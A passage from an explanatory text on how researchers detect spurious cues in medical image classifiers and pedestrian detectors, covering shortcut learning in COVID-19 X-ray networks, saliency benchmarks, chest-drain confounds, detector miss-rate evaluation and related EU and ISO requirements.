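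Conversion is useful for someone who wants a more interpretable replacement. It is less useful for finding out why an existing network made a mistake, because the further training changes the weights. If the converted network relies on a hospital tag, the original may not have, and the tester would have to edit the X-rays and run the original network to find out.

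## What have visualisations shown about medical and pedestrian detectors?

A tester needs some idea of what to edit in an X-ray before running the original network on the edited image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, got their ideas from two kinds of visualisation and then tested them.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups published convolutional networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Many had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. DeGrave and colleagues built a DenseNet-121 detector the same way, using a collection of 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and a collection of 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between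 the collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore correlated with the diagnosis.

The network did well on new X-rays from the same two collections, but lost about half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first dataset. The problem persisted when the researchers used simpler models, and when they kept the original kind of network but counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

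This suggested spurious cues but did not identify them. For that, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a random X-ray without COVID-19 from the training set, and $\alpha$ is a random point on the path from $x'$ to the X-ray under study. A black pixel can therefore get a nonzero score, which is impossible with a black baseline.

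Some of the heat fell on the lungs, but much of it was on laterality markers (letters that label the left or right side of the body), arrows, the image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive X-ray, the strongest heat was in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

The second visualisation came from CycleGAN, a pair of image generators. One learned to make negative X-rays look positive and the other learned the reverse, with the requirement that applying both would restore the original. The generators changed how cloudy the lungs looked, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. They were trained without the classifiers, so these changes show how the collections differ, not what the classifiers use. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the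 alterations included enough of their cues to change the answer, but this test can't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited one property at a time. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders up into the top corners, where they tended to be in positive X-rays. As a control, they made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. The last column below is derived from their p-values.

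| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of −5.63 divides the odds by about 280, and a change of +13.85 multiplies them by about a million. The random patches had unnatural edges too, so edges alone are unlikely to explain the result. The results are good evidence that the markers and the position of the shoulders affected the output. They are slightly weaker evidence that these were decision cues, because the figures come from individual X-rays and don't show whether the diagnosis changed. For example, an X-ray that started at log odds of −20 would still be negative after a rise of 13.85.

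### Spurious cues that work in other hospitals

Testing a network in a new hospital can miss a spurious cue that is also present there. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patients' positions in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, about as well in the new hospitals as in the old ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use signs of sex to predict the disease and still pass the test in a new hospital.

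DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They reasoned that half of the performance had disappeared in new hospitals, and that some of the rest could come from spurious cues that work everywhere. This estimate is less secure than the results of the edits, because different X-ray machines can also change how genuine signs look, so even a network that used only the lungs might lose some accuracy in new hospitals.

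### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Many medical studies compare the heatmap with the area that a radiologist considers diseased, without editing the image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. It used convolutional networks trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and covered ten kinds of finding, from fluid around the lungs to pacemakers and tubes.

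Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined it again to measure how well radiologists agree. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping only the scores above a threshold. They measured overlap as the area two outlines share, divided by the area either one covers. For example, two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. They also measured the hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the radiologists' outline.

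Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally gave the best results. By the preprint's figures, its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one X-ray. We expect Grad-CAM's coarse grid to cause some of this gap, whichever cue the network used.

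The results for pacemakers, tubes and other devices are harder to explain. The networks detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest pixel in the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on a device only 35.7% of the time. The networks may have used something that often appears alongside devices, or they may have used the devices themselves and Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the heatmap.

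Good agreement between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline would be ambiguous too. One of the ten findings is pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the drain may run through the area a radiologist would outline. A network that recognised only the drain could therefore produce a heatmap in the right place. So could a network that used a tag in the corner of the image, if the heatmap method tended to mark the lungs whatever cue the network used.

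The radiologists' outlines also vary. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better than that of the second group of radiologists. This seems more likely to be because consolidations have vague edges, which people draw differently, than because Grad-CAM located the disease better than the radiologists did.

Researchers still use such agreement as evidence that a network is safe to interpret. *HybridCATNet* (2026), which combines a convolutional network and a transformer to detect pneumonia, reports that in 92.7% of 300 X-rays the heatmap covered more than 70% of the area that radiologists had marked. Clinicians gave the heatmaps an average of 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. The study's overlap of 0.81 shows that its heatmaps were much tighter than a map of the whole chest, which would also cover the marked area. None of these figures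 measures how the diagnosis would respond if the marked area changed.

In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from X-rays that the network had classified correctly. They judged 95% of the maps to match the expected area completely or partly, and noted heat on visible artefacts in 9%. These 9% are worth following up, because a spurious cue often leads to the correct answer. Removing the artefacts and running the network again would show whether any of those answers depended on them.

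This problem remains even when a network's design makes its evidence easier to locate. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) presents a patch-based network that classifies X-rays about as well as an ordinary convolutional network, with an average AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908 on the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues used. Its evaluation includes the hit rate against experts' outlines, but a patch inside an outline could contain either the disease or the drain, so a hit does not show which one the network used.

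### Chest drains in a vision transformer

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the drain itself. Their classifier was RAD-DINO, a vision transformer whose weights they left fixed, with a single trained linear layer on top. Because RAD-DINO is a transformer, the results are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

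They chose 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert in which the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. The 100 test patients fell into four equal groups, including patients with an untreated pneumothorax and patients with a drain but no visible pneumothorax. The main measure was the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

To find spurious cues, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the transformer's output and kept the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature highlighted in the X-rays and scored it from 0 to 10. Under one set of instructions, the score measured whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. Under more general instructions, it measured whether the feature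 marked anything that is not evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 did. Some of these 38 marked heart monitor leads, printed text or the image's borders.

The researchers did not switch these features off. They used them to rank 600 other X-rays, paired high-scoring with low-scoring images of the same diagnosis, and calculated the average difference between the activations in each pair. This gave a direction $v$ in the transformer's output. They then retrained the linear layer with a penalty for depending on that direction:

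$$\mathcal L=\mathcal R+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the usual error, $z$ is the list of activations and $\nu$ measures how much the output depends on $v$. In the simplest version, $\nu$ is the sum of the products of the layer's weights with $v$. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), weights of (3, 4) give 5 and a penalty of $25\lambda$, while weights of (4, −3) give 0 and no penalty. The activations still contain the drain in both cases, but the second layer ignores it.

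Without the penalty, accuracy on the worst group was 33.3%. Training the layer on X-rays balanced between the four groups raised it to 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or slightly exceeded this, and the best results came from penalising several directions at once instead of one. The improvement is evidence that the original layer had used information in those directions and that this had lowered its accuracy on the worst group. This is stronger evidence than a language model's assessment of the features.

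These results don't show that every feature with a high score was a spurious cue. The instructions about tubes worked about as well as the general ones, so the drain may account for most of the improvement, and the borders and text for little or none. Nobody edited them out of the X-rays to check. The test groups were also small, with 25 patients each, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points in a single run, and 56% is hardly better than guessing between two answers.

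The procedure relied in two ways on people's knowledge of the drains, although Fel, Kowal and colleagues call it autonomous and the language model never saw which X-rays had drains. The 600 X-rays used to find the direction were balanced between patients with and without drains. The researchers also chose the settings by accuracy on the worst group in a validation set, which requires drain labels. Both steps required someone to have already thought of drains. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted hospital tags on X-rays raised the same difficulty.

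### Removing patches from a transformer

Transformers also allow a cleaner form of occlusion. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, apply it to ImageNet and, as a medical case study, to the classification of invasive breast masses. A common vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches and can run with one of them missing, whereas a convolutional network needs something in its place. The importance of patch $k$ is

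$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k},$$

the probability of the correct class with all the patches minus the probability without that one. No grey rectangle enters the image, so the network can't respond to its edges.

Kang and colleagues then divide the average importance outside a box around the object by the average inside it, much as Bach and colleagues did with relevance. They also divide the largest value outside the box by the largest inside. Suppose 46 patches inside the box each have an importance of 0.02. Of the 150 patches outside, one contains a tag and has an importance of 0.3, and the rest have none. The ratio of averages is 0.002/0.02 = 0.1, which looks safe, but the ratio of the largest values is 0.3/0.02 = 15.

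Both ratios depend on a box to separate proper cues from spurious ones. In a breast scan, though, tissue around a mass may be medically relevant, and a doctor's mark on the mass would count as proper because it is inside the box. Removing single patches, like other forms of occlusion, can miss a cue that appears twice.

### Why a missed pedestrian is hard to visualise

A pedestrian detector can cause the most harm when it misses a person, but a miss leaves no detected window to visualise. Vondrick and colleagues had such windows when they inverted the HOG features of false alarms, and D-RISE needs a box to explain. A user could draw a box around the missed person by hand, but if the detector finds nobody there in any of the masked images, D-RISE gives every mask a weight of zero and the heatmap is blank.

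When a detector misses a pedestrian, it has often found a candidate box but discarded it because its confidence was too low. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and a woman in a dark coat gets 0.20. A heatmap for her box might show that her head and legs produced most of the 0.20, but not why the score wasn't higher. Perhaps the coat is too dark, a parked car hides her arm, or the detector gives higher scores to people standing on a pavement. To find out, one would have to brighten the coat, remove the car or change the ground, and run the detector again. Removing the car would also require making up the part of the arm it hides.

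Two studies of convolutional pedestrian detectors measure when the detectors fail. Neither makes heatmaps or feature visualisations, or tests which cues the detectors use. To show that a detector relies on legs or zebra crossings, for example, researchers would still need to edit images in the way that DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays.

### Sorting the errors

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, object to the usual way of scoring detectors on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs. This score leaves out people who are less than 50 pixels tall or whose boxes are less than 65% visible. It can therefore exclude a partly hidden person directly in front of the car while counting many distant people on the pavement.

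Their own categories use labels that assign every pixel to a person, a car or some other part of the scene. They first separate people hidden by objects, by other people or by both. The remaining people are clearly visible, and they count as foreground if the car would need to brake for them at once. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, the limit is

$$2+4+\left\lceil\frac{8.33^2}{2\times0.3\times9.81}\right\rceil+\lceil 8.33\times0.4\rceil=2+4+12+4=22\ \text{metres}.$$

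The first two numbers are a safety margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. The third is the braking distance on a slippery road, and the last is the distance the car travels during 0.4 seconds of processing. The brackets mean rounding up. A person 1.7 metres tall at this distance is about 190 pixels high in the photographs. This gave 348 people in the foreground and 1,269 in the background.

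False alarms are also sorted into categories. A box of the wrong size around a real person matters less than a "ghost", a detection with no person nearby, which might make the car brake unnecessarily. Feifel and colleagues trained four kinds of network 11 times each. The table gives the miss rate, in per cent, averaged over several thresholds set by the number of false alarms per image. In the last column, only ghosts count as false alarms.

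| Network | Usual score | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

MDLA-UP-34 is second best on the usual score and worst in the last column. FPN-ResNet-50 has the worst usual score but comes close to the best network in the last column, and their confidence intervals overlap. The usual score could therefore mislead someone choosing a detector for emergency braking.

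The categories can also narrow down the reasons for a miss. If a detector misses someone who is clearly visible and 200 pixels tall, distance and obstacles are unlikely explanations, which leaves properties such as clothing, posture and background. Finding out which of these caused the miss again requires changing one of them.

Feifel and colleagues also give a reason to think that many misses can be examined after all. When they lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found every person in the foreground. Each of the other seven missed at most one person out of 348 (0.29%). Nearly everyone near the car therefore had a candidate box that a method such as D-RISE could use. Running a car at such a low threshold is not a solution, because it also lets through ghosts. Feifel and colleagues recommend the highest threshold at which a detector misses the fewest people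 in the foreground, and even there the detector with the fewest ghosts produced about one for every two images.

### Testing under defined conditions

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) starts from conditions that engineers expect to be dangerous, such as darkness, glare, blur, crowds, small or distant people, and people near vehicles that might hide them. Hüger used a language model to generate the conditions and kept the ones that a program could recognise with little computation. Each condition has a weight, and an image's risk score is the sum of the weights that apply. For example, an image with small pedestrians (0.15), a possible obstruction by a vehicle (0.23) and a crowd (0.08) scores 0.46.

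Hüger applied this to YOLOv8n, a small convolutional detector, using 1,000 images from a car's front camera. Of 200 random images, 34.0% revealed a "critical failure", compared with 98.5% of the 200 images with the highest risk scores.

Most of this increase comes from defining a critical failure as an image with at least one missed person *and* at least one of the risk conditions. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had any risk condition, so a random sample could be expected to have a critical failure rate of about 37% even if the detector missed someone in every image. All 200 high-risk images had a risk condition, so their rate could reach 100%. The detector missed people in nearly all the images with a risk condition, however they were chosen.

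The overall miss rate was lower in the high-risk images (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%), probably because the program used a detector's output to recognise small people, crowds and people near vehicles. An image in which the detector found nobody can't get any of these labels, although it may be the worst failure. Hüger counted the misses using separate human annotations, which keeps the miss rates meaningful, and he acknowledges that the labels and the detector's errors are partly linked. The protocol still tends to overlook scenes in which the detector finds nobody, just as D-RISE produces a blank map when nothing is detected.

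The study's most useful rule is to report how much evidence there is for each condition, which an average over all the images would hide. Only two of the 1,000 images were dark and three had glare, so the results provide almost no evidence about driving at night.

With enough images and accurate labels, tests of this kind can establish how often a detector fails in a given condition, but not whether the condition causes the failures. Images taken in the dark may also show fewer people, different clothes and different streets. Darkening a daytime photograph without changing anything else would come closer to testing the effect of darkness itself.

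### What the law and safety standards ask for

The EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). The people who oversee a system must also be able to interpret its output correctly, using the tools available (Article 14), and the system must be suitably accurate and robust (Article 15). The Act does not prescribe heatmaps or any other method. For cars, it leaves most of these matters to the separate laws on vehicle approval. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for a safety argument supported by evidence such as test results and data analysis. A heatmap could help a radiologist interpret a diagnosis under Articles 13 and 14 if someone had shown it to be faithful for that network. It would not demonstrate accuracy or robustness, and in a safety argument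 for a car it could at most help to explain a failure. Miss rates for people within braking distance, reported with the conditions tested, are much closer to the evidence that such an argument needs.
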